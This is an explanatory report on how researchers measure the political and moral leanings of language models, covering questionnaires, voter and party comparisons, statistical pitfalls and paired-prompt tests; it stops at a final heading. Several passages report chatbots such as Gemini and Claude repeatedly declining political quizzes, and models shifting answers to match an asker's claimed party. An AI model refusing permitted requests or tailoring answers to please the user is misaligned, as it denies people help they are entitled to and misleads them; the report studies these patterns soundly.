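# Measuring the political and moral leanings of language models, and testing whether models differ

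## What is measured and what is compared

A large language model is a computer program that has been trained on a vast body of text and writes replies to users. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek are well-known examples. People ask them about taxes, abortion and what they owe a difficult relative, and many of the answers favour one side. A model's *leaning* is the tendency of its answers towards one political or moral position, as scored by a stated procedure. The definition applies whether or not the model believes anything. Because a leaning depends on the scoring procedure, two careful researchers who use different procedures can report different leanings for the same model without either making a mistake.

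Researchers usually measure a model's leanings with an *instrument*, which is a fixed set of questions, statements or scenarios, called *items*, and a rule for turning the answers into scores. Some borrow questionnaires that political scientists wrote for human voters. Others give the model ordinary writing tasks and have a human reader or a second model judge which way the text slants. They then compare the scores of several models to find out whether the models differ, and the difficulties at this stage are mostly statistical.

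### Why people ask

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows United States federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers factual accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion, the only example in that clause). Developers must also not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The word "intentionally" matters for measurement because a score describes a model's answers and cannot show what its developer intended.

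The order was still in force in October 2026, though the rules under it have changed. Vought (2025), the president's budget director, told agencies in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to write compliance terms into every new contract for a language model. Agencies must request ordinary documentation from the vendor. They may also request the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired-prompt tests on political topics, but the memo sets no pass mark. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised the arrangement for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

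The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, has since softened the wording for its own contracts. A clause mandatory from 19 October 2026 mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government keeps the right to run automated assessments for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in an interview that she did not know what that phrase "means exactly" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Defense Department took a firmer tone. In its memo of 20 October, it supplies contract templates and reminds buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).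 A bill to write the order into statute was introduced in the House in August 2025, and FYI's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later step.

Developers have also made promises about political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with the line "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." Newspapers have begun to check such promises, including The New York Times and The Washington Post, whose tests are discussed below.

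### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers.

*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If token *i* has score *sᵢ*, its probability at temperature *T* is exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*sⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*. Suppose a model must reply "agree" or "disagree" to a statement about rent control, and at a temperature of 1 it agrees 70% of the time. It would agree 84% of the time at 0.5 and 60% of the time at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it would almost always agree.

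If a model splits 70 to 30 between two answers at a temperature of 1, a researcher who asks once has a three-in-ten chance of recording the less common answer. Setting the temperature to zero makes the answer repeatable, but it hides the difference between this model and one that splits 99 to 1. The remedy is to draw several answers to the same prompt (*replicates*) and report how they spread. Trakkr's *Political bias in AI*, a company's public map of six models, plots each model as a cloud of repeated runs for this reason.

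The answer also depends on the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation and that the user may never see. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk's company xAI had given its chatbot, Grok, new instructions to assume that some media information is biased, and that users complained of a tilt to the right. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes an experiment in which the newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at various dates, in effect recreating older versions. "Grok" in such a study means a model together with a particular prompt, so a test of the same model without that prompt may not reflect the version the public uses.

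Models sometimes don't take a position. A *refusal* is an answer in which the model declines the request. Refusals are one kind of *non-response*, which also includes answers that take no side. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer.

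How a scoring rule treats unanswered questions can change the result. Suppose a model takes the left-wing side on nine questions and the right-wing side on three, and refuses eight. It sides with the left on 75% of the questions it answers, but on 45% of all the questions. OpenAI treats a political refusal without a valid justification as a form of bias. Its score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much bias an answer contains but doesn't show whether a model leans left or right.

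### Two political axes and one moral contrast

"Left" and "right" combine at least two disagreements. The *economic* axis concerns how much the state should tax, spend, regulate and own, with the left favoring more and the right less. The *social* axis concerns personal conduct, tradition and authority, and includes questions such as abortion, drugs and the punishment of crime. Its ends are called progressive and conservative, or libertarian and authoritarian, among other names. The Political Compass Test, a popular web questionnaire, scores people on a version of these two axes.

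A person can be on the left on one axis and on the right on the other, and a model can move in both directions at once. *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (FlowingData, 2025) describes a test of Grok by the Times. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. In a single left-right score, these changes would have partly cancelled out, leaving a modest shift to the right.

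The word "liberal" has different meanings in the United States and Europe. In the United States, a liberal is left of centre and supports a larger welfare state and permissive social policy. In much of Europe, a liberal party supports both personal freedom and free markets, so it may be on the economic right. Someone who wants low taxes and legal abortion is a liberal in this European sense but closer to a libertarian in American terms. In this report, "liberal" and "conservative" have their American meanings.

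Moral leanings need a different contrast, between utilitarian and deontological answers. Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. That morning a short-staffed food bank calls, and her help there would get meals to dozens of families. A *utilitarian* answer favours whatever produces the greatest total welfare, so she should go to the food bank if the good done there outweighs the friend's trouble. A *deontological* answer follows a moral rule or duty even where breaking it would have better results, so she should keep her promise. The labels apply to answers and are weak evidence of the reasoning behind them, because a utilitarian who thinks broken promises do lasting damage to trust might also tell her to help the friend.

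### Telling a leaning from luck

Suppose a model answers 20 separate policy questions, taking the left-wing side on 15 and the right-wing side on 5. Does it lean left, or could a model with no leaning have produced that split by chance?

The *null hypothesis* is the default explanation that the researcher tries to rule out. Here, it is that the model is equally likely to answer left or right on every question, like a fair coin. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For 20 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15–5, in either direction, is 0.041. By convention, researchers call a p-value below 0.05 "statistically significant", and this result is just below that threshold. This does not mean that there is a 4% chance that the model has no leaning, because the calculation assumes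 from the start that it has none.

A *confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values for the share of left-wing answers that the model would give over a very long run of such questions. The 95% interval here runs from about 51% to 91%, so twenty questions are barely enough to distinguish a slight leaning from an overwhelming one. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

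*Effect size* is how big the difference is, here 75% against an even 50%, or 25 percentage points. It is easy to confuse with the p-value, which also depends on the amount of data. If the model had answered 2,000 questions and sided with the left on 1,050 of them, the effect would be only 2.5 percentage points, which few users would notice, but the p-value would be about 0.03, lower than before.

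The opposite mistake, calling a model neutral because its result is not significant, probably matters more where a vendor has promised neutrality. Twelve left-wing answers out of 20 give a p-value of 0.50, but the confidence interval for the share of left-wing answers runs from 36% to 81%, so the model could lean strongly left or moderately right. These calculations all assume that the 20 answers are independent, and asking one question 20 times would not make them so.

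### One model, two models, two kinds of model

Studies and headlines often run together three questions: where one model stands, whether two named models differ, and whether two kinds of model differ. The Washington Post's test of June 2026 is a convenient case. Its reporters put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these shares:

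| Model | Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 70% |
| Arya | Gab (US) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (US) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI (US) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google (US) | 7% |

To say where a single model stands, a researcher needs a reference point, and choosing one is partly a political decision. The Post's categories are American. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study, done before Sweden's 2026 election, that used Swedish parties instead. The researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and collected about 148,000 texts, roughly three for every combination of model, task and issue. They classified each text as for, against or neutral, and compared the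 results with the parties' positions. Five models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. The two tests differ in more than their reference point, so they do not show that the American left is the Swedish centre, but they do show that "left-leaning" means little unless the reference point is stated.

Questions of fact also make the zero point harder to set. The Decoder objected to the Post's sorting, arguing that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus. Wherever the evidence favours any party's claim, an accurate model will score as leaning towards that party, and the two principles in the American order will then conflict.

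Comparing two named models requires no zero point, since both can answer the same items under the same rule. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, but measured against an even balance, it still leaned left. Some gaps in the table look solid, such as 80% against 7%, but the three-point gap between Claude and Grok amounts to a single answer in a test of about 30 questions. A ranking may also change with the instrument. The Chalmers team found that GPT wrote mostly neutral and balanced texts, while the Post's reporters got their most one-sided answers from it. The two tests used different questions and tasks, and perhaps different versions of the model.

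It is much harder to establish whether two *kinds* of model differ. The table includes only one Chinese model, DeepSeek, so it is weak evidence of a difference between Chinese and American models. DeepSeek scored 70%, against an average of 44% for the five American models, but one of those five scored higher than DeepSeek. Asking DeepSeek another thousand questions would measure its own leaning very precisely but add no information about other Chinese models. The comparison between models marketed as conservative or "anti-woke" (Arya and Grok, averaging 45%) and the other four (averaging 50%) is hardly stronger, because the first group has only two models and scores in the second range from 7% to 80%.

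## Political leaning as a questionnaire score

Questionnaire studies define a model's political leaning as its position on a scale, which a scoring rule calculates from the model's agreement with a fixed set of statements. The meaning of that position depends on how the questionnaire's makers chose and weighted the statements, and on whether the other points on the scale represent real voters or parties, or are only numbers.

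### Scoring the Political Compass Test

The usual questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001 and seems to have changed little. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, count 62 propositions: 7 on the country and the world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal values, 12 on wider society, 5 on religion and 6 on sex. Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website converts a full set of answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10. The economic coordinate runs from left (negative) to right, and the social coordinate from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian.

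The site does not publish the weight it gives each answer, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) estimated the weights in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 randomly generated answer sheets and recorded the coordinates the site returned. Each coordinate is a sum of fixed amounts, one for each answer, so a linear regression can recover those amounts. The team fitted the regression on 322 sheets and tested it on the other 50, where its predictions were off by only about 0.003 points.

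They found that 18 propositions affect only the economic score and 43 affect only the social score. The remaining proposition, on whether a free market needs curbs on monopolies, affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme option to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average (between 0.75 and 1.38, depending on the proposition) and the social score by 0.47 points (between 0.36 and 0.57). The larger economic weights make up for the smaller number of propositions, since 18 times 1.11 and 43 times 0.47 both come to about 20 points, the full width of an axis.

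Suppose a model gives strong answers to three propositions, each with the average weight for its axis. A strong answer is worth half the full swing, measured from the middle of an item.

| Proposition | Answer | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The rich are too highly taxed" | Strongly disagree | −0.555 | |
| "Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold" | Strongly agree | −0.555 | |
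| "The death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes" | Strongly agree | | +0.235 |
| Sum | | −1.11 | +0.235 |

The other 58 scored items contribute in the same way. If the model switched to "strongly agree" on taxing the rich, its economic sum would go from −1.11 to zero. Because each economic answer changes the score so much, chance affects the economic score more than the social one. A model that answered at random would get scores with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. In nearly a third of its attempts, its economic score would be at least two points left or right of centre.

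Debevc and colleagues therefore avoid relying on single attempts. They read the probability a model gives each of the four options directly, weight the options' scores by those probabilities, and average over 300 versions of the prompt. Because the scoring is a plain sum, this gives the average coordinate the model would reach if those prompts were repeated endlessly.

Averaging creates a different problem, because random answers now score near (0, 0), the centre of the compass. A model that scores there may hold moderate positions, or it may be answering without regard to the propositions. To distinguish these, the team took each model's most likely answer to each item and counted how often it pointed to the libertarian left. Random answers would do so about half the time. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from Google, scored 50% on both axes, so its central position is not evidence that it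 holds moderate views. The much larger Gemma 3 27B leaned consistently, scoring 71% on economic items and 70% on social ones, although almost three in ten of its answers pointed the other way.

### What happens to a model that likes to agree

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements whatever their content, a habit known as *acquiescence*. This has little effect on scores from a balanced questionnaire, because agreeing with a left-wing statement cancels out agreeing with a right-wing one. The Political Compass Test is not balanced. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded all 62 propositions by hand and found that agreement is the right-wing answer for 36 and the left-wing answer for 20. The other 6, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things", have no clear political content.

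They used a simpler score than the website's. A strong answer counts as two points to the left or right, a mild answer counts as one, and the net total is divided by the number of items. A model with no political views that mildly agreed with every item would get 36 points on the right and 20 on the left. The difference of 16, divided by 62 items, would give it a right-leaning score of +0.26.

The six models tested in April 2026, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all scored on the left, from −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick to −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the questionnaire is imbalanced, a habit of agreeing would push scores to the right, so it cannot have produced these results. If the models do have that habit, correcting for it would move them further left, which strengthens the finding of a left lean. If a model tended to disagree, however, the imbalance would push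 its score to the left, and the test would exaggerate its lean.

Under the website's own weights, the imbalance is entirely on the social axis. In the reconstruction by Debevc and colleagues, agreeing moves the score left on nine economic items and right on the other nine, so a habit of agreeing has almost no effect on the economic score. The social items split 31 to 12, and a model that always picked the same extreme answer would score more than four points from the centre of that axis. On the official coordinates, "drifting right" therefore means moving towards the authoritarian end.

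Debevc and colleagues report an authoritarian score, +4.36, for a model that strongly *disagrees* with everything. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of the items and may be a sign error. One of their own experiments also suggests an error. When they told models to accept the premise of each statement, the models agreed more readily with some of the most illiberal propositions, such as the claim that a one-party state avoids delays. The social scores of all 12 model variants moved towards the authoritarian end, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points.

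### Comparing models with voters

The centre of the compass is not the position of an average voter in any particular country, so it is hard to tell whom a model at −4 resembles. One remedy is to use questions that real people have already answered. Törnberg and Schimmel put 1,540 questions from the American Trends Panel, a survey panel run by the Pew Research Center, to the same six models. For each question, they compared each model's answers with those Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning Americans gave between 2017 and 2021, to see which group the model was closer to.

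They measured closeness with the *Wasserstein distance*, following Santurkar and colleagues' *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). If each set of answers is pictured as piles of sand on a row of ordered options, the distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by the number of steps it moves.

In an invented example, respondents choose whether the government should do less, about the same, or more for the poor. Democrats split 10%, 20% and 70% across these options, Republicans split 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model answers "more". To turn the Democrats' answers into the model's, 10% of them must move two steps and 20% must move one, giving a distance of 0.4. For the Republicans, 60% must move two steps and 30% must move one, giving 1.5. Dividing by the largest possible distance, two steps, gives 0.20 and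 0.75, so the model is closer to the Democrats. In general, the distance before this division is the sum of |*Fₖ* − *Gₖ*| over the options *k*, where *Fₖ* and *Gₖ* are the shares of the two sets of answers being compared that fall on option *k* or an earlier one. A count of matching answers would ignore the order of the options and treat "about the same" as no nearer to "more" than "less" is.

All six models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of the questions. The parties hardly differ on many of these questions, so being closer to one means little. On the 293 questions where the parties differed most, the share was 75% to 82%. The models also scored on the left of Pew's Political Typology, a 25-item quiz. These results come from questions asked without any introduction, and they change a great deal when the asker claims to be a Republican.

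Unlike the compass, this measure has a clear meaning, but it is specific to one country and one period. Its midpoint lies between the answers that supporters of two American parties gave up to 2021. If Democrats have since moved on some issue, a model whose answers shifted with theirs could appear to have moved away from the party.

### Comparing models with parties

In countries with many parties, researchers can use a *voting-advice questionnaire*, which voters fill in before an election to see which party suits them. The parties respond to the same statements, and the result shows how closely the user's answers match each party's. Hartmann and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT two of these questionnaires, Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Netherlands' StemWijzer, along with the Political Compass Test. According to *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025), Hartmann's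 team found ChatGPT to be pro-environmental and left-libertarian.

Such questionnaires usually have only 20 to 65 statements selected by experts, and a different selection might give a different result. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, replaced the selected statements with nearly everything a parliament had voted on over several years. They collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain, with the votes of 15, 9 and 10 parties respectively. They cut each motion down to the part that proposes action, since the preamble often contains persuasion, and told the model to vote "for" or "against". In the Spanish test it could also abstain, as members of the Spanish parliament can.

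One score measures how closely the model's votes match each party's. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones, such as the Party for Freedom in the Netherlands and Vox in Spain. Most of the models were small or old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the result may not hold for current models.

The team's other score places models and parties on the same map. Its axes come from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties on economic policy and on a cultural scale from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The team used partial least squares, a statistical method, to find the combinations of votes that best track the experts' ratings of the parties, then applied those combinations to the models' votes. As a check, the team left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings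 from its votes. The predictions explained 81% to 97% of the variation in the ratings.

The map supports the idea of a left-wing bloc of models less than the agreement scores do. In the Netherlands the models were at roughly 4 to 6 on the economic axis, the middle of a scale from 0 to 10. On the cultural axis they were at 5 to 6, while the progressive parties were at 1 to 2, and the parties nearest the models included the Christian Democrats. Chen and colleagues still describe the models in all three countries as centre-left and liberal-progressive, which fits the Norwegian results better than the Dutch ones. As on the compass, a central position on this map is weak evidence of centrist views, because a model that voted erratically would probably end up near the middle too.

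Real motions do not remove the problem of acquiescence either. A model that tends to vote "for" will agree more often with the parties that support the most motions, even if it does not particularly favour their ideas.

Chen and colleagues used the motions for a test that ordinary questionnaires do not allow. They repeated the votes with a party's name attached to each motion, whether or not that party had proposed it, and measured how the model's support changed. If a model backed 600 of 1,000 anonymous motions but only 520 when they were attributed to Vox, its index for Vox would be −8%. Most models backed fewer motions when they were attributed to right-wing parties, and the effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. The text of the motions stayed the same, so the drop is a reaction to the party and cannot come from the choice of motions.

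### Forced choices

Most of these scores rest on *forced choice*, where the prompt requires the model to pick one of the listed options and write nothing else. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this format affects the answers. According to *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), it found that models' answers flip when they are forced into the test's format, and change again when the model may answer freely or the researcher slightly rewords the prompt. A model that would normally weigh both sides of an argument about abortion must pick one, and even the order of the options may decide which. Few people talk to chatbots this way, so the score may be a poor guide to the answers they receive.

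Evidence from Debevc and colleagues suggests that forced choice does not create the left lean. The lean remained when models wrote an answer in their own words and then chose the option that matched it. Compared with direct choice, the scores moved about 0.7 points further towards the left and the libertarian end, though the uncertainty range included no change. When models also reasoned before answering, the scores moved 1.9 points towards the left and 1.5 points towards the libertarian end. These sizes are rough because only 12 prompts per model were strictly comparable.

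Kamal and colleagues have a different objection. They trained each of four small open models a little further on eight sets of text, four political and four nonpolitical. The training often shifted the models' compass scores, and nonpolitical text did so about as often as political text. They argue that a person does not change sides after reading mathematical formulae, so it is doubtful that the test measures in models what it measures in people. This is a stronger objection to treating the score as a conviction than to treating it as a description of answers, since a model with altered weights is a different model and may really answer differently.

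### A better questionnaire

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object to the propositions in the Political Compass Test. The test's makers have published little about how they developed or tried out the items, some of which are irrelevant and others loaded. The team compared the test with political items from the World Values Survey, an academic survey with documented methods. They put 89 statements from the two sources to 11 models, using 30 versions of the prompt and running each three times, which produced 88,110 responses. Most prompts allowed free text, and a trained classifier labelled the replies as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

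Their score takes the share of left-wing statements a model agrees with and subtracts the share it disagrees with, then does the same for right-wing statements. The final score is the right-wing result minus the left-wing result, divided by two, so it runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). For example, a model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% gets +0.5 for that side. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, it gets −0.3 for that side, and its final score is (−0.3 − 0.5)/2, or −0.4. A model that agreed with everything would get +1 on both sides and a final score of zero, however many items each side has, so the formula removes the drift that affects the Political Compass Test.

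The two questionnaires gave noticeably different scores for several models. The Political Compass Test exaggerated the overall left lean of GPT-3.5 and the cultural lean of three others. Two items on welfare show how wording can affect the score. GPT-3.5 agreed with a compass item that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with a World Values Survey item that the government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. Many voters would probably agree with both.

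The order of the models changed less than their scores. Faulborn and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that the questionnaires rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau was 0.71 for economic items and 0.6 for cultural ones. With 11 models there are 55 pairs, so about 8 pairs switched order on economic items and 11 on cultural items. If the compass places one model to the left of another, there is therefore a real risk that a better questionnaire would place them in the opposite order.

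Faulborn and colleagues say their results do not discredit earlier work with the compass. No model in their study was clearly on the right on either questionnaire, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. Models that developers had trained to follow instructions were further left than the raw versions. Together with the Pew comparisons and the parliamentary votes, these results are fairly good evidence that the models tested lean left of centre, though newer models have since replaced most of them. How far left they appear depends much more on the instrument than the direction does.

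### Unanswered questions as missing data

Dropping the items a model declines assumes that the missing answers would have split the same way as the rest. In the earlier example, where a model refused eight of 20 questions, this gave a left-wing share of 75%. Had the model answered all 20, the share could have been anywhere from 45% to 85%. The assumption is least plausible when a model avoids the most divisive topics, because a lean would matter most on those topics.

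Researchers handle missing or unclear answers differently. Törnberg and Schimmel excluded the 6.8% of baseline replies they could not turn into an answer. Kamal and colleagues discarded the whole test if a model failed to respond to some of the questions, leaving 2,693 of a planned 2,880 tests. Faulborn and colleagues kept only replies that their classifier was confident about, and so lost about a third of their data. They kept neutral replies, which count in the total and pull a model's score towards zero.

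Wachter and colleagues instead estimate separately whether a model answers and which way it leans. They use *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together. They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, along with versions of each that they had trained to be liberal or conservative. Each of the six versions replied in free text to 105 statements about economic and social issues in the United States, 105 times per statement. Another model then sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

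In the first stage, the probability that a model avoids item *i* is

1 / (1 + exp(−*αᵢ*(*θ* − *βᵢ*))).

Here *θ* is the model's general reluctance to take sides. The threshold *βᵢ* is the level of reluctance at which a model avoids the item half the time, so even fairly forthcoming models avoid items with a low threshold. *αᵢ* measures how sharply the item separates reluctant models from willing ones. If a model's reluctance is one unit above the threshold, it avoids the item 73% of the time when *αᵢ* is 1, and 88% of the time when *αᵢ* is 2.

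The second stage uses only the replies that took a position. It applies a similar curve to each step between neighbouring answers, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", and *θ* now stands for the model's place between left and right. Each step on each statement has its own threshold, so strong agreement can mean more on one statement than on another. Statements that separate left from right more sharply get more weight. These weights come from the data, whereas the makers of the Political Compass Test set theirs by hand. The thresholds also make it fairer to compare models that skipped different statements. But the estimate will still be wrong if a model skips the statements where its lean is strongest, because those answers are missing from the data.

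GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position in 92.55% of its replies and Llama in 55.02%, while the versions trained to be partisan did so in between 0.4% and 13%. When the two original models did answer, they fell between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that such models are less biased than earlier studies suggested. The evidence on avoidance is good, since a forced-choice test would have recorded an opinion from GPT-3.5 on all 105 statements. The evidence on direction is much weaker, because GPT-3.5 took a position on only about eight statements in a typical run, and a model that falls between its liberal and conservative versions could still lean substantially to one side.

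Faulborn and colleagues also let GPT-3.5 answer mostly in free text and found a large left lean. The two teams used different prompts, different classifiers to sort the replies, and possibly different versions of the model. A reply that sets out both sides and then adds a mild preference could count as avoidance in one study and as agreement in the other.

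## Political slant in ordinary answers

When a chatbot explains a tax bill or drafts a letter to a councillor, the text can favour one political side through what it includes, omits and praises. *Slant* is the political direction that a reader or a judging model assigns to a free-text answer. *Even-handedness* means responding to a pair of mirrored requests from opposite political sides with equal quality, willingness and hedging.

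A model's position on a questionnaire doesn't establish whether its ordinary answers are slanted. A model might decline to respond to every proposition on the Political Compass Test, and so have no position, yet write a strong essay for gun control and a weak one against it. Another model might pick left-wing options when forced to choose, but write equally good essays for both sides.

### Four meanings of neutrality

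Researchers who test whether a model is neutral may be looking for any of four things:

- *No position*: the answer does not favour a side.
- *Equal treatment*: the model handles mirrored requests equally well.
- *Equal approval*: people on opposite sides of the issue approve of the answer to the same degree.
- *Closeness to the median voter*: the answer matches the view of the voter who has as many people to the left as to the right.

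Suppose a state has a minimum wage of $10, and half its voters want less than $13 while the other half want more. A user asks what the minimum wage should be, and the model replies "$13, phased in over three years". The answer matches the median voter, but it fails the test of taking no position. Only a survey could show whether it earns equal approval, since employers who want $10 might dislike it much more than campaigners who want $17. Judging equal treatment would require comparing this answer with the model's response to a second request. If the model had refused to discuss wages, it would have taken no position, and both sides might have given the refusal equally low approval.

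The median voter may be closer to one party than the other. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put American voters on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The median voter was at about 0.30, so a model halfway between the two groups would be to the right of most voters.

### Mirrored requests

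*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic tests for equal treatment with *paired prompts*, such as one request from a supporter of Democratic healthcare policy and another from a supporter of Republican policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records how often replies acknowledge opposing views and how often the tested model refuses.

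Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of replies, compared with 31% to 35% for Sonnet 4.5, Grok and Llama. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok to 9% for Llama.

Two competitors scored slightly higher than the company's own models, even though the company used its own model as the grader, which could have favored them. A bigger problem is that the test conditions differed. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their public system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, so GPT-5's score may not reflect how ChatGPT behaves for its users.

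These percentages also don't show which side a model favors. Llama's 66% doesn't show which side got the worse replies, and a model that added caveats to every conservative essay and to no liberal one would acknowledge opposing views 50% of the time, the same as a model that added them to half of the essays on each side.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) recorded which side the models helped more. The team applied Anthropic's style of grading to 12,318 pairs of texts written by 11 models in 16 languages. One text in each pair argued for something, such as "environmental policies" or "migration flows", and the other argued against it. The judge found 14.5% of the pairs uneven, and in those pairs the "for" side got the better help 11.5 times as often as the "against" side. The models also hedged more when they argued against something, by 0.43 points on a five-point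 scale. The uneven pairs clustered on gender, immigration and climate change. On these topics "for" is usually the left-wing side in American terms, although the team did not label the sides politically. A general reluctance to argue against things could explain some of the gap, but not why it is so much wider on these three topics.

### Realistic conversations

OpenAI tests something closer to taking no position. Its staff wrote about 500 questions meant to resemble what people ask ChatGPT. Each of 100 topics comes in five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged from either side. On immigration, the charged liberal question complains of "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, then looks for five faults in each answer:

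- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user did not ask for that
- refusing without a valid reason

On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. These numbers mean little in absolute terms, because even OpenAI's reference examples of objective answers score above zero. The models showed little bias on neutral and mild questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. The models may go along with liberal anger more readily, or the liberal questions may simply be more provocative, since the charged questions from the two sides don't match exactly.

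OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, nearly 1% of political answers could show signs of bias and the estimate would still be correct.

### What readers perceive

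Both companies used a model to judge whether answers were biased, but the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models, then showed Americans the answers without naming the models and asked them to compare the slant of two answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 assessments from 10,007 people, an average of 18 each.

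*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people perceived a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a slant, because hostility to the other party cannot explain why they found the answers too favourable to their own. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. xAI's models had the second-strongest, although the company has promised unbiased output.

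For example, when asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because executions rule out a second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Readers found neutral answers like this less biased and better, and said they would be more likely to use a model that wrote them.

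### Approval from both sides

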